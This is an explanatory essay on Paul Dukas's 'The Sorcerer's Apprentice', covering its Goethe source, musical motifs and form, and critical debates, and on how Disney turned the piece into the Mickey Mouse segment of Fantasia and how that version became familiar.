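# The Sorcerer's Apprentice in Dukas's music and Disney's Fantasia

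## What story does Dukas's piece tell, and how does the music tell it?

*L'apprenti sorcier* (*The Sorcerer's Apprentice*) is an orchestral piece of about ten minutes, written in 1897 by the French composer Paul Dukas (1865–1935). Its story comes from *Der Zauberlehrling*, a ballad Johann Wolfgang von Goethe had written a hundred years earlier. Dukas subtitled the piece "scherzo after a ballad by Goethe". A scherzo (Italian for "joke") is a fast and usually playful movement. Dukas was hard on his own work and destroyed as many scores as he completed, according to *Laura Watson, Paul Dukas* (Clifton, 2024), a review of the first major English biography of the composer. Of the seven major compositions he left, this one quickly became the best known, decades before Walt Disney cast Mickey Mouse as the apprentice.

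### The ballad and the printed program

In Goethe's ballad, an old sorcerer has gone out, and his apprentice uses a formula he memorized by watching him to make a broom stand on two legs, grow a head and fetch water from the river for a bath. The broom works very fast, and when the tubs are full the apprentice finds that he has forgotten the word that would turn it back. He begs, curses and threatens while the water pours over the thresholds. Finally he splits the broom with an axe, but both halves get up and carry water. He calls for his master, who comes home and sends the broom back to its corner. Goethe took the plot from the Greek satirist Lucian, whose second-century version has a pestle instead of a broom.

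Dukas turned the story into a symphonic poem, an orchestral piece in one movement that takes its subject from a story, poem or picture. Franz Liszt invented the genre in 1848. Composers of such pieces often attached a program, a text describing what the music depicts. Many also used motifs, which are short, recognizable musical figures that return in changed forms and can stand for a person or a thing.

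The program of *L'apprenti sorcier* is Henri Blaze de Bury's French prose translation of Goethe's ballad, which the publisher Durand printed at the front of the 1897 score. The translation keeps all of Goethe's events: the bath to be filled, the forgotten word, the broom split in two, and the master's return. Goethe wrote rhymed stanzas of fixed length with refrains between them, but the translation has no rhyme or meter, and a reader can pick out only the first two refrains. Like the ballad, it has no narrator, which bears on a later dispute about the piece. The apprentice speaks almost the whole text in the present tense, as things happen to him, and the master speaks the last sentence.

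Dukas conducted the first performance in Paris on 18 May 1897, at a concert of the Société nationale de musique, which promoted new French music. Theodore Thomas and the Chicago Orchestra introduced the piece to the United States on 14 January 1899.

### From the first bar to the axe

The score has 940 bars, and five motifs supply most of what happens in them. Their usual names come from the program.

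| Motif | First appearance | How it sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Magic | bars 1–3 | Violins and violas, high and smooth, a repeated figure that drifts downward |
| Incantation | bars 23–33 | Brass, a sharply accented call, three times over |
| Broom | bars 72–99 (first complete statement) | Bassoon, short even notes at a determined marching pace |
| Water | bars 153–159 | Violins and violas, a smooth line that ripples up and down in very small steps |
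| Apprentice | bars 201–206 (first complete statement) | A light, ornamented tune in G major that ends by skipping downward |

The piece opens with a slow 41-bar introduction in F minor. Muted strings play the magic motif over a long-held home note, and solo woodwinds answer with the opening notes of the broom's tune. At bar 14 the tempo jumps for a scrap of the apprentice's motif. The calm returns at bar 18, but at bar 23 muted brass break in very loudly with the incantation. According to the University of Birmingham's *Magic Out of Control*, the incantation might be terrifying if it did not borrow some mischief from the main scherzo tune. Every motif except the water's appears, at least in part, before the story begins. The broom's tune appears here even though the opening paragraph of the program does not mention a broom.

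A thud on the timpani and a long silence follow. The next passage, in which the broom has trouble starting, is probably the best joke in the piece. For thirty bars (42–71) Dukas repeats a fragment of the tune that starts and stalls. At bar 72 the bassoon finally plays the whole tune, and the broom gets going.

Dukas then builds tension between bars 117 and 144 by alternating the magic and broom motifs at shorter and shorter intervals while the tempo quickens. The water enters at bar 153, and a few bars later the trumpets take up the broom's tune at full volume. The apprentice's tune appears in full at bar 201, and its dozen bars are the only plainly happy passage in an otherwise shadowy and tense piece. This is probably about where the apprentice in the program shouts "Bravo!" at his new servant.

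Dukas shows the apprentice losing control by breaking up and altering the motifs. Each is whole and distinct when it first appears, but later returns in pieces, stretched, louder, or on top of another. From bar 273, a fragment of the broom's tune repeats insistently for about fifty bars, with flutes and glockenspiel joining the violins. The apprentice's tune returns at bar 330 as an anxious, smooth line in the strings, and from bar 357 only its ending is left, repeated fast and very loud. The water motif, which descended at first, climbs in short surges in bars 402–444, during which the broom's tune shrinks to three rising notes.

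From bar 456 all the woodwinds and strings play the water music, which swells and ebbs in waves. It is as loud as the broom's music and gradually becomes more prominent. The incantation returns from bar 534, but only at moderate volume and fading, so the water and magic music cover it. This would fit an apprentice who knows how to start the spell but has forgotten how to stop it, though the program doesn't mention a second attempt at the formula, so listeners have to supply that explanation themselves.

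Near bar 620 the build-up breaks off. The orchestra drops from very loud to very soft, the texture thins to almost nothing, and a single fortissimo accent from every family of instruments represents the axe.

### After the axe

"Now I hope and I breathe", the apprentice says in the program, but his relief lasts only about ten bars. At bar 629 the stalling fragment from the start of the story returns quietly, and by bar 651 the broom's tune is whole again. From bar 675 to bar 699, Dukas sets the tune in canon, with a second part playing the same tune a little behind the first. The two matching parts directly depict the two halves of the broom, which are copies of each other.

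The second loss of control is much shorter than the first, taking 309 bars (620 to 928) instead of 578 (42 to 619), because Dukas leaves out steps. The water music and the broom's tune no longer take turns but build up in layers as the volume rises. By bar 750 the tempo has increased and only the opening of the broom's tune is left, repeating. Between bars 867 and 903 the magic motif drops into the low register, stays there and rises again, while the score tells the players to press ahead. At bar 924 everything slows, and the whole orchestra plays the incantation, fortissimo and very sustained. This motif had faded away under the water music before the axe fell, and the flood stops when the master uses it.

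The program ends here, but the music continues for a few more bars. The slow tempo of the introduction returns, and violins and violas softly play the magic motif. Over it, a solo viola plays a mournful phrase. The University of Birmingham note interprets this as the apprentice begging his master's forgiveness. That is a natural way to hear the passage, but Blaze de Bury's text contains no apology. The apprentice's last words are a cry for help, so any remorse comes from Dukas or his listeners.

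Then, in the last two bars, the full orchestra plays the opening notes of the broom's tune, fast and fortissimo, and stops. This could mean that the master has not quite tamed the broom. Laura Watson, the biographer whose book Clifton reviews, hears the broom scurrying away on the sorcerer's orders. Michael Steinberg, in his Boston Symphony Orchestra concert note *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, hears a reminder that the piece is a scherzo after all. Listeners can tell from these two bars that the broom is moving again, but not whether it is disobeying or doing as it was told.

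Writers describe the piece's form in different ways. Watson calls it a modified sonata-rondo (in a rondo, one main tune keeps returning between episodes), while Steinberg speaks of continuing variations. The piece also divides fairly naturally into two unequal parts at the axe blow, with slow music before the first and after the second. These descriptions are largely compatible, since they all describe a few tunes that keep returning in altered form.

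The way the tunes return is closer to Goethe's stanzas and refrains than to the prose translation in the score, which omits most of the refrains. The subtitle also names Goethe's ballad, not the translation. Dukas may therefore have had the original poem's form in mind as well as its plot. The evidence is thin, though, because tunes return in most orchestral music of the period.

### How closely the music follows the poem

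The first critics disagreed about whether the piece depicted Goethe's ballad. A week after the premiere, the music columnist of *L'Écho de Paris* wrote that Dukas had followed the ballad's text extremely faithfully. In March 1899, Henri Barbedette wrote in *Le Ménestrel* that the piece represented anything you like except Goethe's ballad.

The two men were taking sides in a larger argument. Liszt and his allies held that a poem or a picture could govern a piece of music, while the party of Johannes Brahms and the critic Eduard Hanslick thought that music should follow its own forms. Camille Saint-Saëns had written symphonic poems himself, but the day after Barbedette's review appeared he wrote to the publisher Auguste Durand that he did not favor pieces that tell a story. He saw no place for music in them unless it was pure music, devoted to form and to expressing an aesthetic character.

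Dukas had thought about how music tells a story more than most composers, since he was also a working critic who wrote more than 400 articles. He disliked descriptive music overloaded with detail, and he avoided subjects that were too long or too general. Yet he wrote that "the idea must engender the form", and he thought the reverse inconceivable. *L'apprenti sorcier* is a fair example. The program describes a long wave of lost control, a moment of relief, and a shorter second wave, and the music has the same outline in the same proportions. Dukas does imitate particular things (the axe, the splashing, the doubled broom), but he tells the story mainly through the overall form, which comes from the apprentice's situation.

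Barbedette still had a point. Someone who heard the piece without knowing its title would notice a march that gets out of hand, breaks off, restarts and suddenly stops, but couldn't tell that the story involves a bath. The semiologist Jean-Jacques Nattiez made the same argument in 1990, using the opening of the piece as his example. *Telling Tales* (Millard, 2018), a survey of theories of musical narrative, quotes him as saying "I need to know that it is a symphonic poem" before listening for a story. Nattiez adds that a story requires causes, and that music can only put one thing after another. For example, a listener can't tell from the notes alone that the axe blow causes the canon.

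Millard replies by citing the literary theorist Roland Barthes, who held that readers of any story habitually assume earlier events cause later ones. Listeners can do the same, which supports the idea that people hear stories in music. But Nattiez's main point still holds for *L'apprenti sorcier*, because listeners need the program to know which causes to infer.

In *Unsung Voices* (1991), where she expanded her 1989 article "What the Sorcerer Said", the musicologist Carolyn Abbate asks who "speaks" in the piece. In Millard's account, her argument depends on the distinction between diegesis, which is telling about events, and mimesis, which is acting them out. A narrative in the full sense is told afterwards, from a safe distance that gives the teller some power over what happened. Music has no past tense, so the piece is, in Abbate's words, "not a retelling of events, but rather a depiction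 of events", and the listener goes through them as they happen, without the teller's distance.

Two objections to this come from other theorists. Edward T. Cone distinguished a first hearing, in which the listener follows the plot as it comes, from later ones, in which the listener moves between memory and the present moment. Someone who knows the piece recognizes the stalling fragment at bar 629 and knows what is about to happen. Cone is surely right about how people listen, but a listener who remembers the piece is not a narrator.

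Karol Berger's objection goes further. He counts drama as well as storytelling among the ways of representing human action. He also argues that repetition can give music something like a narrator's voice, because listeners are meant to recognize a repeated phrase as something already said, except where the form requires the repeat. Abbate had taken repetition as evidence for her own view, since stories do not normally return to the same material at regular intervals.

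The slow music at the beginning and end of *L'apprenti sorcier* is the best place to test this. It stands outside the action, introduces most of the motifs, and returns after the flood, much as a storyteller might open and close a tale. For the nearly nine hundred bars in between, Abbate's description seems right. The printed program supports her, since its apprentice also lives through the events rather than looking back on them. If the frame does amount to a narrator, Dukas invented one that his text did not have. Watson avoids the problem by treating the piece as "less textual than theatrical", with the orchestral sound conveying the action. Dukas himself had praised the "picturesque power of music" in an 1894 article.

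Carlo Caballero's "Silence, Echo" (2004) replies directly to Abbate. According to Bibliolore's *Dukas and the uncanny*, Caballero drew on details of the score, Dukas's unpublished notes and the structure of Goethe's poem to conclude that the broom is an agent of the uncanny, in Sigmund Freud's 1919 sense of a familiar thing that has become strange and frightening. On this reading, the piece is a peculiar kind of fiction that points to the impossibility of mastery and casts doubt even on the master's success. Clifton reports that James Parakilas had earlier heard a much tidier story in which the apprentice gives an order that starts the broom and the master gives one that halts it. Parakilas's reading accounts for the piece very well as far as bar 938.

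## How did the piece become a Mickey Mouse film?

Walt Disney chose *L'apprenti sorcier* because it already had a story. Since 1929 his studio had been making the *Silly Symphonies*, shorts in which animators timed the action to music, most of it by the studio's own composers. In *Birthplace of Fantasia*, the Disney archivist David R. Smith (1976) explains that *Snow White and the Seven Dwarfs*, the studio's first feature, was setting a standard that the ordinary shorts could not meet. Disney wanted to try an existing composition with a plot, and nobody objected when someone suggested Dukas.

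Disney also wanted to help Mickey Mouse. By 1936 audiences had come to prefer Donald Duck and Goofy, and according to McNellis (2021) in *Orchestrator and Conductor Leopold Stokowski*, the new short was supposed to boost Mickey's renown. *Sorcerer Apprentice Mickey* (Korkis, 2013), which was written for a fan site but quotes many studio documents, gives two reasons for the decline. Mickey had become a role model, which limited what he could do on screen, and Disney worried that audiences no longer liked Mickey's voice. Playing a disobedient apprentice who never speaks would have avoided both problems.

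### The rights and the conductor

Disney first asked about the music rights in May 1937, and two months later the studio signed an agreement with the publisher's American agent. On 31 July his brother Roy, who managed the studio's finances, wrote to him with the terms. The studio could use all or part of the music in one cartoon of about nine minutes, and could adapt it.

At first the story team planned the film around recordings by the Italian conductor Arturo Toscanini, according to the Walt Disney Family Museum's *Fantasia in Eight Parts*. Then Disney met Leopold Stokowski at Chasen's, a Hollywood restaurant. Stokowski had conducted the Philadelphia Orchestra since 1912, been on the cover of *Time*, and already appeared in Hollywood films. In a 1967 letter, he recalled dining alone when Disney, at a nearby table, suggested they sit together. Disney described the short and asked if Stokowski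 liked the music, and Stokowski said he would be happy to cooperate.

In other versions, Stokowski takes more of the initiative. In D23's *Stokowski Arrives in Los Angeles to Record The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, a page from Disney's official fan club, he already knows about the plan and offers to conduct for free. The magazine Click (1941) also reported that he heard about the idea and offered his services. The museum dates the meeting to 1938, which must be wrong, because Disney wrote on 26 October 1937 that he was "all steamed up" about working with Stokowski. By then Disney had a crew working on the story and hoped to record the music soon. Disney's New York representative met Stokowski on a train and reported that the offer was serious.

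Stokowski eventually signed a contract, on 16 December 1937, and received $5,000 rather than working for free. Decades later, the contract came up in a lawsuit over home-video profits, *Philadelphia Orchestra Ass'n v. Walt Disney Co.* The judge's opinion (McGlynn, 1993) confirms that the contract covered only a short film and required Stokowski to "select and employ a complete symphony orchestra".

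### Choosing the apprentice

The story was well under way before he signed. The first director, Perce Pearce, and the story man Carl Fallberg had a rough version by 9 November. On 15 November the studio announced the film to its staff of about 700 and gave them a synopsis and a form with twenty questions about what might happen in it. They had until 27 November to reply. Pearce told them that the film would have no dialogue or sound effects and should thrill its audience without going for belly laughs. Carl Barks, who later became famous for his Donald Duck comics, suggested that Mickey should raise two waterspouts and make them dance.

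The announcement named Mickey as the star, but some people at the studio wanted Dopey, the mute dwarf from *Snow White*. That film was five weeks from opening, and Disney thought using its characters in shorts would weaken its impact. In the finished film, Mickey still wears a version of Dopey's costume, with soft brown shoes and a long robe whose sleeves slip down over his hands.

In a letter that reached Disney on 29 November, Stokowski proposed replacing Mickey with "an entirely new personality" who could represent every person in the audience. He told Disney to discard the suggestion if it did not interest him, and Disney seems to have ignored it. Fanning, in *15 Fascinating Facts About Fantasia*, argues that Mickey already was that everyman. A new character also would not have helped Mickey's popularity, which was half the reason for making the film.

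Disney did draw on Stokowski's profession as a conductor. At a story meeting on 13 November, Disney discussed a dream in which the apprentice, a "typical little man", has complete control of the earth and its elements. The story artist Joe Grant told the Los Angeles Times in 1990 that he had suggested that Mickey conduct the waves, and that Disney had answered, "Why not conduct the whole universe?" Disney told his team to caricature a conductor and asked for shots from below, as if the camera were looking up at him on his podium.

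### The midnight session

The recording began at midnight on 9 January 1938 and took three hours. Disney's own sound stage was too small, so the studio used one in Culver City. Writers call the place Pathé, Selznick or Culver Studios, all names the same lot had at different times. Stokowski picked the musicians from Hollywood's session players and chose the late hour because he thought it would keep them alert. The usual count is 85 players. Aldred's *Fantastic Fantasia* gives 84, and *Experiences in Road-Showing Walt Disney's "Fantasia"* (Garity and Jones, 1942) gives 100. William Garity was the engineer in charge, but the 100 looks like a round number. *Victor matrix PCS-09979*, an entry in the Discography of American Historical Recordings, gives 29 January, the date when the record company Victor dubbed the music from film to wax.

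Film sound in 1938 was a photographic track printed along the edge of the film, and its range from quietest to loudest was much narrower than an orchestra's. Aldred puts the two ranges at 50 and 80 decibels. He says Stokowski persuaded Disney that an ordinary track would ruin the drama of the music. Stokowski had experimented with recording for years, and he proposed dividing the orchestra into sections and playing them back through several channels.

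Garity therefore planned to record each section on its own channel. The engineers could then adjust the loudness of each channel while copying them onto a new track, for example to bring up the bassoon's march or hold back the brass without calling the players in again. This worked only if each microphone picked up mainly its own section, so the engineers built a semicircular shell on the stage and divided it into five compartments with double plywood partitions.

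Low notes went through the plywood partitions, so the channels were never properly separate in the bass. The partitions also kept the musicians at the back of each compartment from hearing the other sections well enough to stay together, a serious problem in a piece whose tempo changes so often. Moving the players toward the front of the shell helped them hear but let more of their sound spill into the neighboring channels, so Garity could not use this arrangement to get both an orchestra that played together and fully separate channels.

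There was time for only one rehearsal, and the sections were not recorded separately as planned. Garity was "very disappointed" with the results, but Stokowski insisted that the recording was satisfactory, and the studio kept it. According to Garity, the studio had to wait until 24 January to film Stokowski conducting because his tailcoat had not arrived.

### Drawing Mickey and the sorcerer

Animation started on 21 January, less than two weeks after the session. Pearce and Fallberg had moved to *Bambi* by then or would soon do so. The new director, James Algar, gave Preston Blair the scene in which Mickey wakes from his dream. Les Clark, the studio's Mickey specialist, did much of the character's animation, while Blair and Ed Love animated the brooms. The layout artist Tom Codrick turned the storyboard sketches into small gouache paintings with bolder color and lighting than in any earlier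 Disney short.

Fred Moore, who had also animated Dopey, redesigned Mickey for the film, adding pupils to eyes that had been plain black ovals. The pupils let animators show where Mickey was looking, which matters a great deal in a film without dialogue. The studio told its animators to keep him cute, short and chunky, never more than three heads high, and to show Moore their first key drawings. YourClassical's *The genesis of 'Fantasia'* credits the redesign to another animator, Riley Thompson, who did work on Mickey. But the instructions that Korkis quotes name Moore as the person helping everyone on the picture with the character, so Moore is much more likely to have been the designer.

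The studio filmed live performers for the animators to study. For Mickey's struggle through the flood, an athlete from the University of California, Los Angeles, ran and jumped across a sound stage with barrels in his way. The silent-film actor Nigel De Brulier played the sorcerer. Fallberg found him a robe and a pointed hat at a Hollywood costume house, and someone pasted white stars and crescent moons on the hat.

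Bill Tytla, who animated the sorcerer, worked from De Brulier's performance but also gave the character Disney's habit of raising one eyebrow in disapproval. Disney called this "that dirty 'Disney' look".

The sorcerer's name, Yen Sid, continues the joke, since it is "Disney" spelled backwards. It is unclear when the name was first used. Korkis says that the studio dubbed the character "Yensid", in one word, but gives no date. Fanning uses the same spelling and lists it among the little-known names of *Fantasia*'s characters. Neither cites a production document. The name may well have started as a private joke among people at whom Disney had raised his eyebrow, but that is a guess. Audiences in 1940 would not have learned it from the film, which has almost no dialogue.

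### From one cartoon to a feature

The studio showed a rough version on 12 April 1938 with a handful of scenes unfinished. On 10 June Roy Disney wrote that the picture was practically complete and looked grand. He was much less happy about the cost, which had passed $125,000, three to four times that of a regular *Silly Symphony*. A short could not earn that much back on its own. Roy thought the studio's only chance was to sell it to the public as a special event, and he urged his brother to keep further spending to a minimum.

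Ben Sharpsteen, a production supervisor on *Fantasia*, recalled that Walt Disney saw the trouble with the expensive cartoon as an opportunity to combine several musical numbers and present them as a concert. The cartoon would then be one part of a full evening's program, which could be sold at feature prices.

This is the usual explanation for *Fantasia*, and it is probably right about why the short never came out alone, but it does not fully explain where the idea of a longer film came from. The studio was asking about extending Stokowski's contract in February 1938, a few weeks after animation began, when it can hardly have spent most of the $125,000. According to a press article from the period, reprinted in Cartoon Research's *Animation Anecdotes*, Disney planned to animate Rimsky-Korsakov's "The Flight of the Bumble Bee" next, then find three more subjects and release all five together.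 The Walt Disney Family Museum credits Stokowski with suggesting a series of musical shorts, and Click credits him with suggesting a full-length picture. Disney and Stokowski evidently wanted to do more of this work before the cost of the short gave them a commercial reason to do it as a feature.

In September 1938 Stokowski returned to the studio to help choose the music for the film, then called *The Concert Feature*. Deems Taylor, a composer and critic known from radio, joined him and later became the film's on-screen host. On 29 September about sixty of Disney's artists watched a rough version of the Mickey segment, and one of them remembered the crowd applauding "until their hands were red". The group settled on a list of pieces the next morning, which it later changed.

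A new contract with Stokowski, dated 18 January 1939, replaced the one for the short. It paid him $125,000, twenty-five times his first fee and about as much as the whole Mickey cartoon had cost. This figure comes from *Muller v. Walt Disney Productions* (Goettel, 1994), the judge's opinion in a suit by Stokowski's executor. Some accounts give $80,000 plus royalties, but the opinion is the better authority because it takes its figure from the ninth paragraph of the contract.

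In April 1939 the engineers recorded the rest of the music with the Philadelphia Orchestra in its own hall, the Academy of Music, which had excellent acoustics, and did not repeat the plywood experiment. They placed 33 microphones around the players and ran the recording machines in the basement. The studio did not re-record Dukas's piece there, so the Mickey segment is the only one in *Fantasia* without the Philadelphia players. YourClassical cites the animation historian John Canemaker as saying that nobody heard the difference, because Stokowski could get his characteristic sound from any orchestra.

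Disney wanted the segment to extend beyond the screen. In September 1938 he talked about projecting shadows of marching brooms on the theater walls and playing the sound of rushing water from behind the audience. The studio never produced the shadows, but it did develop Fantasound with the electronics company RCA. This system sent three channels of music to loudspeakers behind the screen and could also use others around the auditorium. In 1940 the studio filmed new footage of Stokowski, including a shot in which he pretends to shake someone's hand. The animators then added Mickey, who runs up to the podium to congratulate him.

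The short, whose $125,000 cost had alarmed Roy Disney, became part of a film that cost about $2.28 million. *Fantasia* opened on 13 November 1940 at the Broadway Theatre in New York, where the amplifiers and power supplies for the sound took up more than thirty feet of racks. Mickey had made his debut in *Steamboat Willie* at the same theater, then called the Colony, twelve years earlier.

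## What did the film change, and how did its version become the familiar one?

While *Fantasia* was in production, Disney told his staff that the music in their ordinary cartoons always played under the action, but that here "we're supposed to be picturing this music". According to The Nation's *Fantasia*, a review from the film's first release, the booklet for the first audiences went further, claiming that the artists "simply listened" and tried to capture whatever the music painted in their imaginations. That can't be quite true of the Mickey segment, because the staff had a synopsis of Goethe's story almost two months before Stokowski recorded the music. They also changed the story considerably.

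The Nation's reviewer thought Disney's pictures spoiled most of the music in the film, especially Beethoven's. The reviewer made an exception for Dukas's piece, seeing "no problem" in illustrating it because it already had a conventional story, and called Mickey "a natural" as the apprentice.

### The pictures and the score

As the strings quietly play the magic motif in the slow introduction, Yen Sid conjures a bat out of smoke and turns it into a butterfly, while Mickey trudges about with two buckets of water. Yen Sid yawns, puts down his hat and goes upstairs. Mickey puts the hat on and gestures at a broom, and the brass incantation accompanies his spell.

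The film keeps Dukas's joke about the broom that has trouble starting. While a fragment of the tune starts and stalls (bars 42–71), the broom jerks, stands up and sprouts arms for the buckets. When the bassoon plays the whole tune, the broom walks off in step with the music. Mickey leads it to the well and back, sits down in the sorcerer's chair and falls asleep.

Mickey's dream takes up part of the long build-up between the apprentice's happy tune at bar 201 and the axe at about bar 620. He stands on a high rock and conducts, steering stars and comets across the sky, then bringing up clouds, lightning and enormous waves. Dukas wrote this stretch as a loss of control, but the film uses it for a fantasy of complete control, so the audience can hear that something is going wrong while Mickey enjoys himself. He wakes to find the room flooding.

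When Mickey tries to stop the broom, it walks over him, and he picks up an axe. The attack comes at the climax, where Dukas put it, but the film shows it only in silhouette. According to YourClassical, the scene shows the influence of German Expressionism, the style of distorted sets and heavy shadows in German films of the 1920s, and this Mickey is a long way from the cheerful mouse of *Steamboat Willie*.

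After a short calm, the stalling fragment returns at bar 629, and the splinters begin to stir. Each grows into a complete broom with arms and buckets. Dukas's two-part canon at bar 675 suits two brooms, but the film shows an army marching. The army fits the music better a little later, when the water music and the broom's tune build up together and sound at least as much like a crowd as a pair.

Mickey floats away on the sorcerer's book of spells and leafs through it for a remedy as a whirlpool pulls him around. Then Yen Sid appears. The full orchestra plays the incantation at bar 924, and the water parts in front of him and drains away. In the slow music that follows, a dripping Mickey hands back the hat and the broom and picks up his buckets. Anyone who has seen this scene will probably hear the solo viola in this passage as an apology.

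The film also settles what the broom is doing in Dukas's last two bars. Yen Sid swats Mickey with it and Mickey runs, so the broom is neither rebelling nor following orders.

### What the film changed

| | Printed program, 1897 | Film, 1940 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for fetching water | The apprentice's own idea, once the master is out | A chore that the sorcerer has set |
| Vessel | A bath | A cauldron |
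| Means of magic | A formula learned by watching | A borrowed hat and gestures |
| While the water rises | The apprentice is awake and has forgotten the word | Mickey is asleep |
| After the axe | Two brooms | A great many brooms |
| How the master returns | The apprentice calls for him | He comes without a call |

In the first row, the film changes what the apprentice has done wrong. In Goethe's opening lines, which WilderUtopia's *Goethe's "Sorcerer's Apprentice"* gives in English, the apprentice is pleased that the old man has gone out for once and that the spirits will now take orders from him. He wants to do magic, and the bath gives him a use for it. Mickey uses magic to get out of a dull job, at least until he falls asleep and dreams of controlling the universe.

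The hat makes Mickey's borrowed power visible, which is useful in a film without dialogue. In a synopsis by the cable channel TCM, Mickey acquires the sorcerer's powers when he puts the hat on. But Yen Sid, who has the training Mickey lacks, clears the flood before Mickey gives the hat back, so the sorcerer evidently doesn't need it.

The film nearly drops the forgotten magic word. Mickey never speaks a spell on screen, so the animators couldn't show him forgetting one and had him search the book instead. His sleep partly replaces the forgetting, because it lets the flood get well under way before he notices. But it doesn't cause the trouble, since he can't stop the broom when he is awake either.

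Of the film's changes, the army of brooms affects the story most. In the program the axe doubles the problem, but in the film it multiplies it many times over, so Mickey's most forceful attempt to stop the flood is by far his worst mistake.

### Where the cauldron comes from

The animation omits the order to fetch water. Mickey is already carrying buckets when he first appears, and Deems Taylor, the film's on-screen host, explains why before the animation begins. *A pictorial history of the movies* (1943), a book Taylor worked on himself, calls him the film's "general apologist and between-numbers commentator".

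In the *longer introduction to "The Sorcerer's Apprentice"*, available on the Italian film site dicinema.it (2025), Taylor describes a legend almost 2,000 years old about a bright young apprentice who starts practicing "the boss's best magic tricks" before he has learned to control them. One day, "told by his master to carry water to fill a cauldron", he brings a broomstick to life to do it for him, then forgets the formula that would stop it.

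Neither Goethe's ballad nor the French translation in Dukas's score contains that order, and both have a bath where Taylor has a cauldron. But Taylor presents the chore as part of the ancient legend, so a viewer who didn't know the ballad would have had no reason to suspect the film had added it.

The wording is probably accurate, though the evidence is imperfect. A French site, choisirunfilm.fr's *Fantasia (1940)*, has nearly the same text, including the cauldron, but users submit the quotations on such sites and often copy them from one another. TCM's synopsis gives some independent support for the opening, since it also mentions "a definite story" and a 2,000-year-old legend.

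Audiences have not always heard this introduction. In 1942 the distributor, RKO, had *Fantasia* cut from more than two hours to eighty minutes, which removed most of Taylor's commentary. The 1946 reissue restored his scenes in a shortened form. In 1982 the studio replaced them with a brief narration by Hugh Douglas, reasoning that audiences now knew more about music, and in 1985 Tim Matheson became the narrator. Taylor's scenes returned in 1990, again in the shortened 1946 version. It is unclear whether that version mentioned the cauldron. Dicinema.it labels its text the longer introduction, so it may well come from the fuller version that the studio restored for the 2000 DVD. Much of Taylor's original sound had deteriorated by then, so the actor Corey Burton re-recorded all of his lines. Most copies sold since use Burton's recording, including the mention of the cauldron.

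### From box-office failure to familiar image

At least two films used Dukas's piece before *Fantasia*. *The Wizard's Apprentice*, a live-action short directed by Sidney Levee, came out in 1930 as one of four films set to classical music. A year later the German artist Oskar Fischinger set his abstract film *Study No. 8* to the piece. Fischinger later worked for Disney on the Bach segment of *Fantasia*, but left in 1939 because the studio found his designs too abstract for a mass audience. Neither earlier film gave the public a lasting picture of the apprentice, though Fischinger did not intend his to do so.

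*Fantasia* did not immediately make its version of the story familiar to many people. It opened as a roadshow, a limited run with reserved seats and high prices, and played in only thirteen American cities. It ran for 57 weeks in New York, but the sound equipment cost $85,000 per installation, and Disney had to lease the theaters. By April 1941 the first eleven engagements had taken $1.3 million, little more than half of what the film had cost to make. The war closed off Europe, which normally supplied as much as 45 percent of the studio's income. In 1942 RKO released a shortened version as the lower half of a double bill with a western, *Valley of the Sun*.

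The film began to make a profit only after its reissue in December 1969, when students took it up as a psychedelic experience. Most of its audience came later. The fiftieth-anniversary reissue earned $25 million in the United States in 1990, and by October 1994 the home video had sold 21.7 million copies worldwide. In 1990 the Library of Congress added *Fantasia* to the National Film Registry, which lists films of cultural, historical or aesthetic importance.

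All of this concerns the whole film, and cassette sales don't show which of the eight segments buyers liked or remembered. Disney's choice of what to reuse is better evidence. Cartoon Research's *Walt Disney's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" on Records* lists a narrated record of the segment from 1958, which Disney reissued several times in the 1960s and again in 2004 and 2015. A picture-book version from 1995, with "an army of walking brooms", was back in print in 2018. Its publisher, Penguin Random House (2018), called the segment the film's most-beloved, though publishers tend to make such claims about their own books.

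The segment returned in the sequel, *Fantasia 2000*. Cartoon Research's *The 85th Anniversary of "Fantasia"* credits that film to Walt's nephew Roy E. Disney, who had long wanted to continue his uncle's project. The Mickey segment was the only one from 1940, alongside seven new ones. The film kept Stokowski's midnight recording, according to the fan-written Walt Disney Animation Studios Wikia, although the soundtrack album has a new performance by a London orchestra. Disney has also used *Fantasia* in theme parks, video games and touring concerts. This reuse shows that the company expected people to recognize Mickey in the hat, and it gave them many more chances to become familiar with him.

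Writers on the story or the music now assume that their readers will think of Mickey. Steinberg, in his Boston Symphony Orchestra note, is sure that *Fantasia* introduced many of his readers to the piece, as it did him. According to a Hollywood Bowl program note, the music may bring the mouse to mind but is just as good without him. The Chicago Symphony Orchestra credits the film with giving the piece "pop-culture immortality". Maria Tatar, a scholar of fairy tales, writes in *Jack Zipes's THE SORCERER'S APPRENTICE* (2017) that many people grew up with Mickey as the apprentice and never looked further into the story.

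These writers report impressions, and none cites a survey. They also write in English, mostly for Americans. A German who learned Goethe's ballad at school might well think of something else first.

The details people mention are stronger evidence of the film's influence. In *Magic as Power and (Self-)Knowledge* (2017), a book review, Nada Kujundžić writes that the words "sorcerer's apprentice" are most likely to call up Mickey in a pointy blue hat, struggling with "a legion of animate brooms". Goethe's poem has no such hat and only two brooms. Alan Price's review of the same book, *a magical apprenticeship* (2017), remembers the brooms as mops, but still has them marching relentlessly in large numbers. When people describe the tale using details that Disney added, the film has clearly shaped how they picture it. The reviews don't show how many people picture it that way, or whether Dukas's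 piece, already his best-known work long before 1940, would have stayed famous without the film.

### A lesson in obedience?

Both reviewers were discussing *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (2017), an anthology of more than fifty tales edited by Jack Zipes, a leading scholar of fairy tales. Zipes divides the stories into two main kinds. In "Humiliated Apprentice" tales, a bungler misuses magic and his master has to rescue him. In "Rebellious Apprentice" tales, the pupil learns enough magic to defeat a cruel master and go free. Zipes much prefers the rebels, and the anthology includes 35 "Rebellious Apprentice" tales and 13 "Humiliated Apprentice" tales.

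Zipes classes Disney's version among the stories of the humiliated apprentice. In a passage that Price quotes, he says its message is that "young people are to obey omnipotent people", and that they will cause chaos if they use their mentors' power before those mentors have fully formed them. According to Kujundžić, Zipes also holds that the film, with the picture books it inspired, was decisive in bringing the humiliated apprentice into children's literature, and that it "infantilized" the tale by turning it into a warning to obey authority.

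The historical claim is plausible, given how often Disney reissued the story for young children, but much of what Zipes dislikes is older than the film. His anthology also puts Lucian and Goethe among the humiliation tales, and Goethe's master comes home to clean up after a foolish pupil. But Disney did strengthen the lesson by giving the apprentice an order that he evades, making him small and childlike, and ending with a smack from the broom.

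*The Oedipal dynamic of 'The Sorcerer's Apprentice' (from Fantasia, 1940)* (2024), a short essay in a psychiatry journal, presents the same ending as reassuring because Mickey goes "(almost entirely) unpunished". It treats Yen Sid as a father and Mickey as a small boy who loves him, envies him and wants to take his place. On this reading, Mickey does what such a child both wishes and fears to do, and his father saves and forgives him.

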